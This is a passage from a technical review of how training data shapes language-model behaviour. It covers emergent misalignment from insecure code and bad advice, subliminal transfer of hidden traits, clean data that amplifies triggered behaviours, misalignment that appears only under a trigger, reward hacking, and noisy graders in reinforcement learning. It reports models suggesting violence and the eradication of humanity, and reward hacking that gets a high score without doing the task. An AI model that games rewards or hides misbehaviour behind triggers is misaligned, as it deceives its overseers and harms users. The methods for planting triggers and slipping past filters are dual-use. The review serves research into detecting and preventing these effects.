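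The missing experiment would hold a realistic classifier's miss rate fixed, scale the model well beyond 5 billion weights, and measure both its capabilities and its loss. Without that experiment, the trend up to 5 billion weights is a reason to filter, but it can't establish how accurate a filter for a much larger model must be.

Filtering seems to work less well against inclinations than against knowledge. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering has worked for whole fields of science, but not for toxic language, compliance with harmful requests or some niche scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small number of documents that a filter can remove, whereas it needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a request. A model can piece together such behaviour from ordinary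 text, so even a filter with perfect recall might leave in most of what the model needs to learn it.

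## Why existing knowledge lowers the number of examples needed

A model that already has most of what an inclination requires should need few examples to acquire it. Bayes' rule quantifies this. A learner gives each candidate rule a prior probability, and each example then raises or lowers the odds of one rule against another. A behaviour that fits what the model already knows starts with better odds, so it needs less evidence.

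### How evidence adds up

Take two opposite rules for a yes-or-no question, so that one always answers "yes" where the other answers "no". Labels follow the right rule with a probability of 1 − η. A correct label multiplies the odds of the right rule by (1 − η)/η, and a wrong label divides them by the same number. In logarithms, a correct label adds ln((1 − η)/η) to the log odds and a wrong one subtracts it. Each example therefore adds on average

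(1 − 2η) · ln((1 − η)/η).

At η = 0.4, each example raises the log odds of the right rule by an average of 0.2 × 0.405, or about 0.081. If the rule starts with odds of 2^−20, about one in a million, its log odds must rise by 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9, to reach even odds. That takes about 171 examples. A rule with prior odds of 2^−200 needs ten times as many.

| Noise rate η | Average gain per example | Examples needed from 2^−20 | Examples needed from 2^−200 |
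|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.76 | 8 | 79 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 25 | 252 |
| 0.40 | 0.081 | 171 | 1,710 |
| 0.45 | 0.020 | 691 | 6,910 |
| 0.49 | 0.0008 | 17,300 | 173,000 |

The exponents 20 and 200 can be read as the number of bits needed to specify the rule, given what the model has already learned. "Answer Michael in German" might take 20 bits for a model that can already write German. Specifying the German language itself to a model that was not trained on it would take millions of bits.

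When η is close to one half, the average gain is about 2(1 − 2η)², so the inverse-square law holds here too. The prior has the same role as the number of candidate rules in Angluin and Laird's bound, since a learner that considers a million rules equally likely gives each of them odds of about 2^−20. The actual gain varies by chance. After 171 examples at η = 0.4, the log odds typically lie about 5 above or below zero, and the learner needs about 360 examples to favour the right rule 98% of the time.

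The sum assumes independent examples, so ten copies of one document should count once. It also assumes that the noise rate is known and that the learner is choosing between only two rules, which disagree on every example. Examples on which the rules agree, such as unrelated text, add nothing to the sum.

The assumption that training uses all the evidence in each example is more doubtful. At a noise rate of 1%, a Bayesian learner would overcome prior odds of 2^−200 in about 31 examples. Yet 100 documents were not enough for Souly and colleagues' models to learn to write gibberish after a trigger, although almost nothing in the data contradicted that rule. Either the rule's prior odds were far lower than its short description suggests, or gradient descent used only a small part of the evidence. The formula is therefore better for comparing behaviours than for predicting how many examples each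 one needs.

Measuring a model's prior is also hard. The obvious method is to sample answers before training and count how many show the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) sampled 400 answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and an automatic judge found none harmful. This suggests a rate below about 1%, but the sample is far too small to distinguish 2^−20 from 2^−200. Researchers can calculate the probability of one particular answer, however small, but this doesn't give the probability of the behaviour, because a behaviour can appear in countless different answers and any long answer is improbable whatever rule produced it. The rate also depends on the prompt, since a model that never insults users by default may do so readily when it plays a villain.

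### From insecure code to bad character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. By a simple count, the training data contained no examples of these behaviours. According to Nadaf, harmful answers made up 20% of answers to 8 selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

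One explanation is that the model treats the code as evidence about its author. During pretraining it learned to predict text by many kinds of people, including malicious ones. "The author is malicious" is therefore a hypothesis with a fairly high prior, and it accounts for all 6,000 examples. It also affects how the author would write about money, politics and everything else. A second experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. They presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, which gave its author an innocent reason to write it, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

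The rival explanation is that training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and that broad misalignment is a side effect because some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour too. This explanation does not involve inference about an author.

Nadaf looked for a representation of bad character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's internal activity should reflect how it represented the speaker. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space that captured most of the difference. The directions from different subject areas overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

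Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate test, Nadaf added them to the original model without fine-tuning.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at increasing strength | 0% to 45.4% |

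This is good evidence that the model could already represent bad character before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning used that representation. But the treatment that prevented broad misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. All the measurements come from one model that had already been trained as an assistant, so they can't show whether pretraining created the representation.

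Nadaf's evidence that the author's apparent intent matters is weaker. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% harder than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, but ordinary chat data pushed in that direction at least as strongly. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. This smaller model did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

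If the model infers a character, bad advice in four subjects should be stronger evidence of that character than the same amount in one, because carelessness about code alone has other explanations. Nadaf kept the total at about 230,000 tokens and found that spreading it over four subjects produced misaligned answers 27% of the time, compared with an average of 15% for single subjects, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to fixed answers, showed a small extra effect from combining subjects.

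### Examples with unequal influence

The calculation above gives every correct label the same weight. In general, an example adds

ln( P(example | rule) / P(example | rival rule) )

to the log odds. If a malicious adviser is ten times as likely as a careless one to write a certain answer, that answer adds 2.3. If the malicious adviser is only 1.1 times as likely to write it, the answer adds 0.095, and it takes 24 such answers to supply the same evidence. An answer that a careless adviser is more likely to write counts against malice, even if the advice is bad.

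In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual training examples differ in influence. They fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to about 45% of a varied set of test questions. They then estimated each example's influence by how closely its gradient matched the gradient that would make misaligned test answers more probable. To check the estimates, they retrained the model on selected parts of the data, with 12 runs for each selection.

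Removing a random fifth of the advice made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The difference was larger when the training set was only 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, with one selection producing misalignment rates of up to 60% and another only 20%.

Both cases used the same number of examples, all of them bad advice, so a threshold given as a number of examples means little unless it specifies which examples. A random 5% of the data also produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. The Bayesian sum can't explain this if all the examples support the same rule, and Paulo and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

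A single pass over 1% of the data (59 examples, or four gradient steps at 16 examples per batch) caused little misalignment. Repeating the most influential 1% until the model had taken as many steps as with the full dataset restored most of the misalignment. Repeating the least influential 1% barely raised the misalignment rate. A few influential examples can therefore replace thousands of typical ones if repeated often enough, contrary to the assumption that copies add no evidence.

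The most influential answers tended to be blatantly wrong and overconfident. One told a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential answers recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but hardly malicious. The Bayesian account predicts this kind of difference. However, ratings of wrongness and overconfidence predicted influence only moderately well, and selecting examples by those ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by estimated influence.

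An example's influence also depended on the model. Influence estimates from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. For career and educational advice, estimates from different models sometimes had a negative correlation. In those cases, examples with more influence on one model tended to have less influence on the other. Differences in what the models had already learned could explain this, but so could differences in how their gradients behave.

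A data filter's recall is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the examples it misses affect the model. A classifier that rates how harmful a text is may not catch the most influential examples first. Paulo and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier of harmful requests and answers, to remove the 20% of the career advice that it rated most harmful. This did not significantly change the misalignment rate.

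### Could any unusual data do the same?

Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a model's safety training. If this happens generally, emergent misalignment may have little to do with evidence of bad character. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, followed earlier experiments by others and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two strange but harmless datasets. One contained 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The other contained 200 correct answers to ordinary questions about scatological topics such as manure or stool samples.

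The model gave misaligned answers in 5.88% of coherent replies after training on the unpopular tastes, and in 4.52% after training on the scatological answers. Another group had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code, so by this comparison the harmless data caused as much misalignment as the harmful data.

The comparison is unreliable because measured misalignment rates depend on the judge and the cut-off, so differences of one or two percentage points between studies mean very little. Gupta and colleagues scored the same replies from the model trained on unpopular tastes with different judges and cut-offs, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. In their measurements of a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 27% or 42% depending on whether a score of exactly 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned.

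In a broader test that included three of these critics, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets. They then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained the models on the same questions with good answers, as controls. On a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the model always misbehaves, models trained on the harmful datasets averaged 0.233 and the controls averaged −0.023.

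Fine-tuning on the same subject and format is therefore not enough to cause the effect. The one clear exception was Ministral-3-14B, which scored 0.275 after training on secure code. The secure-code dataset was a looser control because it did not reuse the harmful dataset's questions. Nadaf got a similar result. Training on a harmless mixture of four subjects led to misaligned answers 1% of the time, compared with 27% for the harmful mixture.

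These controls answer only part of the objection, because they use good answers to ordinary questions, which are not strange. None of these studies compared odd harmless data with equally odd harmful data. A defender of the Bayesian account could argue that unpopular tastes are evidence of a contrarian character, which a model might associate with other kinds of defiance. That is possible, but an account that can explain both results after the fact gains little support from either. Nadaf and Paulo and colleagues report high rates, from 28% to 60%, which are harder to attribute to strangeness alone.

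The models in the broader test varied widely in susceptibility. Ministral-3-14B had an average score of 0.565 across the 13 datasets, while Qwen3.8-27B had 0.001. Susceptibility had no clear relationship to model size. Different priors might explain some of the variation, as might the training method, which left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture unchanged. Training on insecure code, the original example of emergent misalignment, produced an average rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but it also made the models more likely to rely on stereotypes, a change that a developer using only those questions would have missed.

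### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, a person can see that the training data is bad, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible trace of it. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists also came to prefer owls, even after the researchers filtered out any references to the trait. The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same original model, but not when they came from different ones.

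A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights w and the teacher has weights w + d, where the small change d gives the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about J·d, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to Jᵀ·J·d. How far this moves the student in the direction of d depends on

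dᵀ · Jᵀ · J · d = |J·d|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input at all, including lists of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it at the same distance in that direction. If the student had started from different weights, its own matrix K would replace one of the two Js. The result, dᵀ·Kᵀ·J·d, could as easily be negative as positive.

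The calculation covers one small step and does not show how many examples a trait needs. But it undermines counting consistent examples by reading them, because the same list of numbers can be a consistent example for one model and pure noise for another. A filter based on the meaning of text has nothing to detect in such a list. In Clarke and colleagues' work, for example, lists of numbers passed on a habit of answering in German between copies of the same model.

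The reliability of subliminal learning is uncertain. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried to induce it in 25 runs with five models and succeeded in fewer than a fifth. However, they describe 50 training examples that openly give "owl" as the answer to a question about favourite animals. Their experiment therefore tests a different effect, and its failures provide little evidence about hidden signals.

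### Learning from a labeller that is often wrong

Existing knowledge can also help a model learn the right answer from wrong labels. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a capable model trains on labels from a less capable one and ends up better than its labeller. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, with an extra training term that favoured confident answers. The fine-tuned model came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

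A weak labeller tends to get the same kinds of questions wrong, so a learner with no prior knowledge would learn its mistakes. But a capable model already has a rule for answering correctly, and it uses the labels mainly to identify the task.

This advantage can disappear as the number of examples grows. Suppose the labeller gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the student compares two rules. Under the first, labels are true answers with 20% random errors. Under the second, labels follow the labeller's own habits, which the student can predict 95% of the time. The second rule gains an average of 0.30 in natural log odds per example because it predicts the labels better. If it starts with odds of 2^−200 because the student would have to work out the labeller's habits from nothing, it overtakes the first rule after about 460 examples. The student gives true answers until then and imitates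 the labeller's mistakes afterwards.

The same reasoning applies to a subject that a developer wants to keep out of a model. Flawed texts about virology could still lead a model to correct answers if it has learned enough biology elsewhere to recognise what the texts are meant to explain. A model without that background would have only the flawed texts to learn from. Filtering out related subjects may therefore reduce how much a model learns from the texts that the filter misses, but it also removes useful knowledge.

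Better labels don't always correct bad behaviour more effectively. Africa and Mani first trained Llama-3.1-8B to hack rewards, that is, to get a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers. They then trained it further, mostly on its own answers, which reduced the hacking. In some runs, they replaced a quarter or half of the training answers with ones from another model, either an 8-billion-weight Llama or the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

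| Answers replaced | Change in reward hacking, weaker labeller | Change in reward hacking, stronger labeller |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

The units of the changes are unclear, but they are presumably relative, because Africa and Mani give a starting rate of 22.78%, which cannot fall by 39 percentage points. If so, the final rates with half the answers replaced were about 14% for the weaker labeller and 22% for the stronger one. The two figures in the first row should describe the same treatment, so the gap between them suggests that chance alone can shift a result by about five points, which is much less than the differences in the last row.

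Africa and Mani suggest that the weaker model's answers may have been more varied, or closer to what the student would write itself. The calculation for subliminal learning suggests another possible explanation. The weaker labeller was either the original Llama-3.1-8B or its instruction-tuned version (the main text and the appendix disagree), and both share the student's starting weights. Imitating the original model would tend to move the student back towards the weights it had before it learned to hack rewards, regardless of the quality of the answers. The 70-billion-weight model does not share those starting weights. This would explain why the weaker labeller helped, but not why the stronger one's answers worked worse than the student's own. Using an equally weak labeller from an unrelated family of models could test this explanation.

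## How clean data can strengthen a weak signal

In noisy-label theory, clean data (here meaning examples that don't show the unwanted behaviour) weakens a rare signal if it contradicts that signal. If the clean data is unrelated, the model needs about the same number of consistent examples to learn the signal, as Souly and colleagues found. Emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow task to unrelated questions, often follows the first pattern. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that when models were trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, how misaligned they became depended on the share of incorrect ones. After training on insecure code, about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment.

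Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also make a model learn a behaviour that the consistent examples barely teach on their own. They call this homeopathic learning, after the unfounded belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

### Number lists, bird names and digits

The experiment with German replies to Michael is the clearest case of clean data strengthening a weak signal. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with two other sets of harmless examples.

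| Consistent examples | Clean examples added | Behaviour measured | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists for Michael | 100,000 lists for other users | German replies to Michael | 0% | 72% |
| 600 archaic bird names for Michael | 20,000 current bird names for other users | 19th-century persona with Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| 500 marked digits labelled "7" | 9,000 unmarked digits with correct labels | Other marked digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

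In the bird experiment, every request was to name a bird, and the archaic and current names came from the same 1838 book. The persona rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge was lenient. A person checked 220 of a second model's replies that the judge had counted as showing the persona, and only 55.5% showed it coherently. Most of the others contained archaic fragments, but these also appeared only in replies to Michael.

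In the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier that could already read digits. The training data contained digits from 0 to 4 with a white square in the bottom right corner, all labelled "7", and correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the square. They then tested the network on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the square added. Without clean data in training, the network rarely classified these as 7s, but it classified 83.5% of *unmarked* digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, because it had learned that low digits are 7s. Adding clean examples of low digits without the square ruled this out. The network then learned that the square means 7, and applied this to digits that had never carried the square in training.

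### Is it only the extra training?

Adding data usually means training for more steps, and the extra steps alone could explain the effect. Clarke and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on only Michael's 5,000 lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took. The model never answered in German. When trained on 100,000 of Michael's lists for almost as long, it never answered in German more than 4% of the time. They ran this check only for the largest mixture, so extra steps could have contributed to the effect at intermediate levels of dilution.

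The digit experiment avoids the problem because every run took 1,500 steps. The network saw each mislabelled digit about 38 times without clean data and only about 8 times with 9,000 clean digits. It still learned the rule about the square better with the clean digits. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead of the low digits reduced the rate to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the improvement either.

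The effect does not depend on repetition either. A model trained just once on each of 50,000 of Michael's lists and a million others answered Michael in German 84% of the time. This makes the result more relevant to pretraining, but Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and all their language-model experiments concern inclinations, not new skills.

### A peak at intermediate shares

When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share written for Michael, the rate of German replies rose and then fell. It was 0% with none of Michael's lists, 58.7% when they made up 30% of the data, and 0% when they made up all of it. A second set of runs peaked lower, at 46% with a 35% share, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain. With bird names, Qwen3-8B showed the persona most often when archaic names made up 2% to 15% of the data, and hardly ever when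 they made up 60% or more.

Lowering the signal share can therefore strengthen or weaken a behaviour, depending on the starting point. Reducing it from 100% to 30% made German replies far more common, but reducing it further to zero removed them.

### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. Each training example has a task feature u, such as a request for a list of numbers, and a trigger feature v, such as the name Michael. The target y is the strength of the unwanted trait in the source of the answer. The regression chooses the two weights that minimise

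Σ (y − w_task · u − w_trigger · v)² + λ(w_task² + w_trigger²).

The penalty λ represents the tendency of fine-tuning to keep a model close to its original state.

Suppose there are 500 consistent examples with task feature u = 3, trigger feature v = 1 and y = 1, and the penalty coefficient is 10. The task feature is larger because a whole request and its answer format presumably register more strongly in the network than one name. The task and the trigger always occur together, so any weights for which 3 · w_task + w_trigger = 1 fit the examples perfectly. These fits differ only in their penalty, which is 10 × (w_task² + w_trigger²). The penalty is 10 if only the trigger has weight (w_trigger = 1) and about 1.1 if only the task does (w_task = 1/3). It is smallest, at 1, when the task weight is 0.3 and the trigger weight is 0.1. The regression's actual weights are almost the same.

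An ordinary chat message from Michael contains the name but doesn't request numbers, so u = 0 and v = 1. The predicted trait is only 0.10, and the model appears to have learned nothing.

Now add 9,500 clean examples with u = 3, v = 0 and y = 0. With the old weights, the regression would predict 0.9 for each of them instead of 0, which adds 9,500 × 0.81, or about 7,700, to the total it is minimising. Shifting the credit to the trigger removes nearly all of this error and raises the penalty by only about 9. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the exact weights:

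90,010 · w_task + 1,500 · w_trigger = 1,500

1,500 · w_task + 510 · w_trigger = 500

The first coefficient is 10,000 examples times 3², plus the penalty of 10, and the others are calculated the same way. Solving the equations gives a task weight of about 0.0003 and a trigger weight of about 0.98. The same 500 examples now produce nearly the full trait whenever Michael's name appears.

For n_p consistent and n_c clean examples, Clarke and colleagues derive the general formula

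L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)),

where L is the fraction of the trait that appears in response to the trigger alone, a is λ/u² and c is λ/v², with u and v taken from the consistent examples. The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the consistent ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With the values above, a is 1.11 and c is 10.

| Consistent examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | Trait on the trigger alone |
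|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | – | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 0 | – | 0.10 |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 9,500 | 1 | 0.33 |

Using a hundred times as many consistent examples makes no difference unless there is clean data to contrast them with. If there are only five consistent examples, the trait stays weak even with plenty of clean data.

Measurements of the model's internal activity support this account. Clarke and colleagues found that an instruction to answer in German shifted this activity by 736. They then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted it in the same direction on ordinary chat messages. After training on Michael's lists alone, the shift was 100 for messages from Michael and 51 for messages from other users, so the model had moved slightly towards German for everyone. After training on the mixture, the shift was 600 for Michael's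 messages, and the change for other users' messages was almost at right angles to the German direction.

### Where the regression fails

The formula predicts that no number of consistent examples alone can teach the trait. But Gemma-3-4b-it, another small language model, began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 of Michael's lists with no clean data, and did so every time after training on 200,000. The formula also predicts the wrong position for the peak. For q = 1, it predicts a peak at a 50% share. A peak at 30% would require a q of about 0.18, which seems too low for lists that answer nearly identical requests.

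The penalty's role in a real network is also uncertain. In the worked example, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 lowers the trigger's effect in the mixture from 0.98 to 0.32. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that restricting how far a model can change made a hidden trait stronger. They fine-tuned models on 25,800 number lists written by a copy told to love cats. A model trained with no restriction named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one whose weights could change in only a few directions did so 87% of the time. They suggest that a hidden preference is a simple change to a model, and that restrictions favour simple changes. Their data had no trigger and no clean examples, so the experiment does not directly test the regression, but it suggests that a penalty in a real network affects more than the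 choice between two features.

The training method also matters. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, Gemma learned to answer in German with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but never with plain gradient descent. Feng and colleagues did pass on the love of cats with plain gradient descent, using a much larger learning rate and 100,000 different lists. Repeating 10,000 lists for the same number of steps did not work. An adaptive optimiser is therefore not necessary, and Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their runs without one may have been too short.

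### Misbehaviour that clean data hides

Clean data can also confine a behaviour to prompts that contain a trigger, when the model would otherwise show it everywhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models eight general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

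Without the instruction, both models appeared well behaved. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. With the instruction, those rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. They were still 22.3% and 31.2% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. On average, more insecure code produced more misalignment, but dilution had little effect when a prompt resembled the training data.

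On some questions, the misalignment rate did not rise steadily with the share of insecure code. For example, when GPT-4o was offered a single wish, its rate fell over part of the range as the share grew. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although they had eight questions in which such a pattern could have appeared by chance. This result is weaker evidence than the German experiment, where the behaviour disappeared without clean data.

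The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, recipes for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were normal. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1's misbehavior was less confined to the trigger, and it gave misaligned answers to some general questions even when only 10% of the recipes were for fish.

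These results also qualify Betley and colleagues' finding that presenting insecure code as course material prevents most of the broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar classroom framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Clean data seems to work better after the bad data than alongside it. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, misalignment under the coding instruction fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the instruction. Wang and colleagues tested their repaired models on general questions, so they could have missed some remaining misalignment of this kind.

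The insecure code in these experiments was harmful on its own, but Clarke and colleagues also found bad data that looked nearly harmless until they diluted it. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 answers that exploited a flawed grading rule, each with an instruction saying that passing the grader was the only goal. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary instruction, the rate under the grading instruction rose to 15.7%. A developer who tests a dataset by training a model on it alone can therefore approve data that would teach the model to misbehave when mixed with other data.

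### When dilution should still work

Clean data can strengthen a signal only if some feature distinguishes the consistent examples from the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number lists, German replies fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%. The same dependence appeared in a test with risky financial advice. Training Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of this advice without a trigger made 19% to 25% of its answers misaligned, and adding 30,000 general instructions lowered this to between 3% and 6%. When the bad examples carried a distinctive instruction, 49% to 54% of answers under that instruction were still misaligned with the same clean data added.

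Removing such features from real data would be hard. A developer might not think of fish as a trigger, and data from one supplier may have a recognisable template. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising templates and other marks of a text's source before mixing datasets, but they have not tested this.

The clean data also has to resemble the consistent examples. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the model gave no German replies. When they replaced only half, the rate of German replies fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Among bird names, the most effective clean examples were modern names for species that had archaic names in Michael's data. Similarity is a matter of degree, however. In the experiment with the grading rule, one set of general instructions still raised misalignment to 9.7%, whereas mathematics problems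 left it at 6.0%, no higher than with the bad data alone.

Finally, a model needs enough consistent examples. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 of Michael's lists. With 500 it answered Michael in German 18% of the time, and with 1,500, 70% of the time. The minimum seems to depend on the batch size. With 500 of Michael's lists, training with batches of 16, 32 or 64 never produced German replies, while training with batches of 256 produced some in all three runs, at rates of up to 24%. A batch of 256 contains 1.3 of Michael's lists on average, while a batch of 64 contains only 0.3.

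Near this minimum, adding clean data dilutes the signal as usual. With 500 of Michael's lists, raising the number of clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 reduced the highest rates from between 10% and 24% to at most 2%. But the model does not strictly need one consistent example per batch. With 1,500 of Michael's lists among 400,000 others, the average batch contained only about half of one of his lists, and the model still reached rates of at least 42%.

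The minimum per batch is even less likely to be a general rule for pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' largest run, a batch of a million tokens would contain one of the 250 trigger documents only about once every thousand steps, yet the model learned the behaviour. Those documents showed the behaviour openly, whereas a single list of numbers contains only a faint trace of German, so the minimum may apply mainly to signals that are weak in each example.

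## Errors in the reward during reinforcement learning

Most of the models described so far learned from examples that existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, and a grader's scores determine which ones training reinforces. The grader is often a program that compares the model's answer with a reference answer or runs the model's code on tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

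The graders that assign rewards in reinforcement learning make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these graders. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

In a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer has −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing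 from the question.

In ordinary training, a wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong answer no matter how unlikely the model was to give it. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference answer does this only if the model writes that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive otherwise.

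### A threshold at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a grader by a single number:

J = P(pass | right answer) − P(pass | wrong answer)

J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. The rule-based checker above has a J of 0.90, and the language model has a J of 0.50.

Right answers get an average reward that is J higher than that of wrong answers, so their average advantage is J/σ higher, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of wrong answers to a question and η the step size, then p changes at the rate

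dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p(1 − p) appears because training can compare right and wrong answers only if the model produces both. The other appears because an update of a given size changes a probability near 0 or 1 less than it changes a probability near 1/2.

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. The share of wrong answers falls to zero if J is positive, has no tendency to rise or fall if J is zero, and rises to one if J is negative.

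Suppose a grader passes 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so J = 0.1, and the model starts out wrong 80% of the time. The grader then passes 62% of all answers, and 77% of the answers it passes are wrong. The model still improves, because a right answer has an average advantage of +0.16 and a wrong one −0.04. With a perfect grader, the advantages would be +2 and −0.5. Solving the equation gives the time, in units of 1/η, until fewer wrong answers remain.

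| Wrong answers remaining | Perfect grader | Grader with J = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 31 | 10 |
| 10% | 8 | 93 | 11 |
| 1% | 23 | 530 | 23 |

At first, training with the noisy grader takes about 1/J = 10 times as long as training with a perfect one. The slowdown is even greater when removing the last mistakes. Once nearly all answers are right, a perfect grader's rewards hardly vary, so σ is small and the few wrong answers get large negative advantages. The noisy grader still fails 30% of right answers, which keeps σ near 0.46. Late in training with the noisy grader, training takes about σ/(ηJp), so using a grader that passed only 50% of wrong answers (J = 0.2) would take about half as long.

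### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems with eight answers per problem. They randomly flipped the results of the real tests to simulate graders of different quality. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| J | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Problems solved after training |
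|---|---|---|---|
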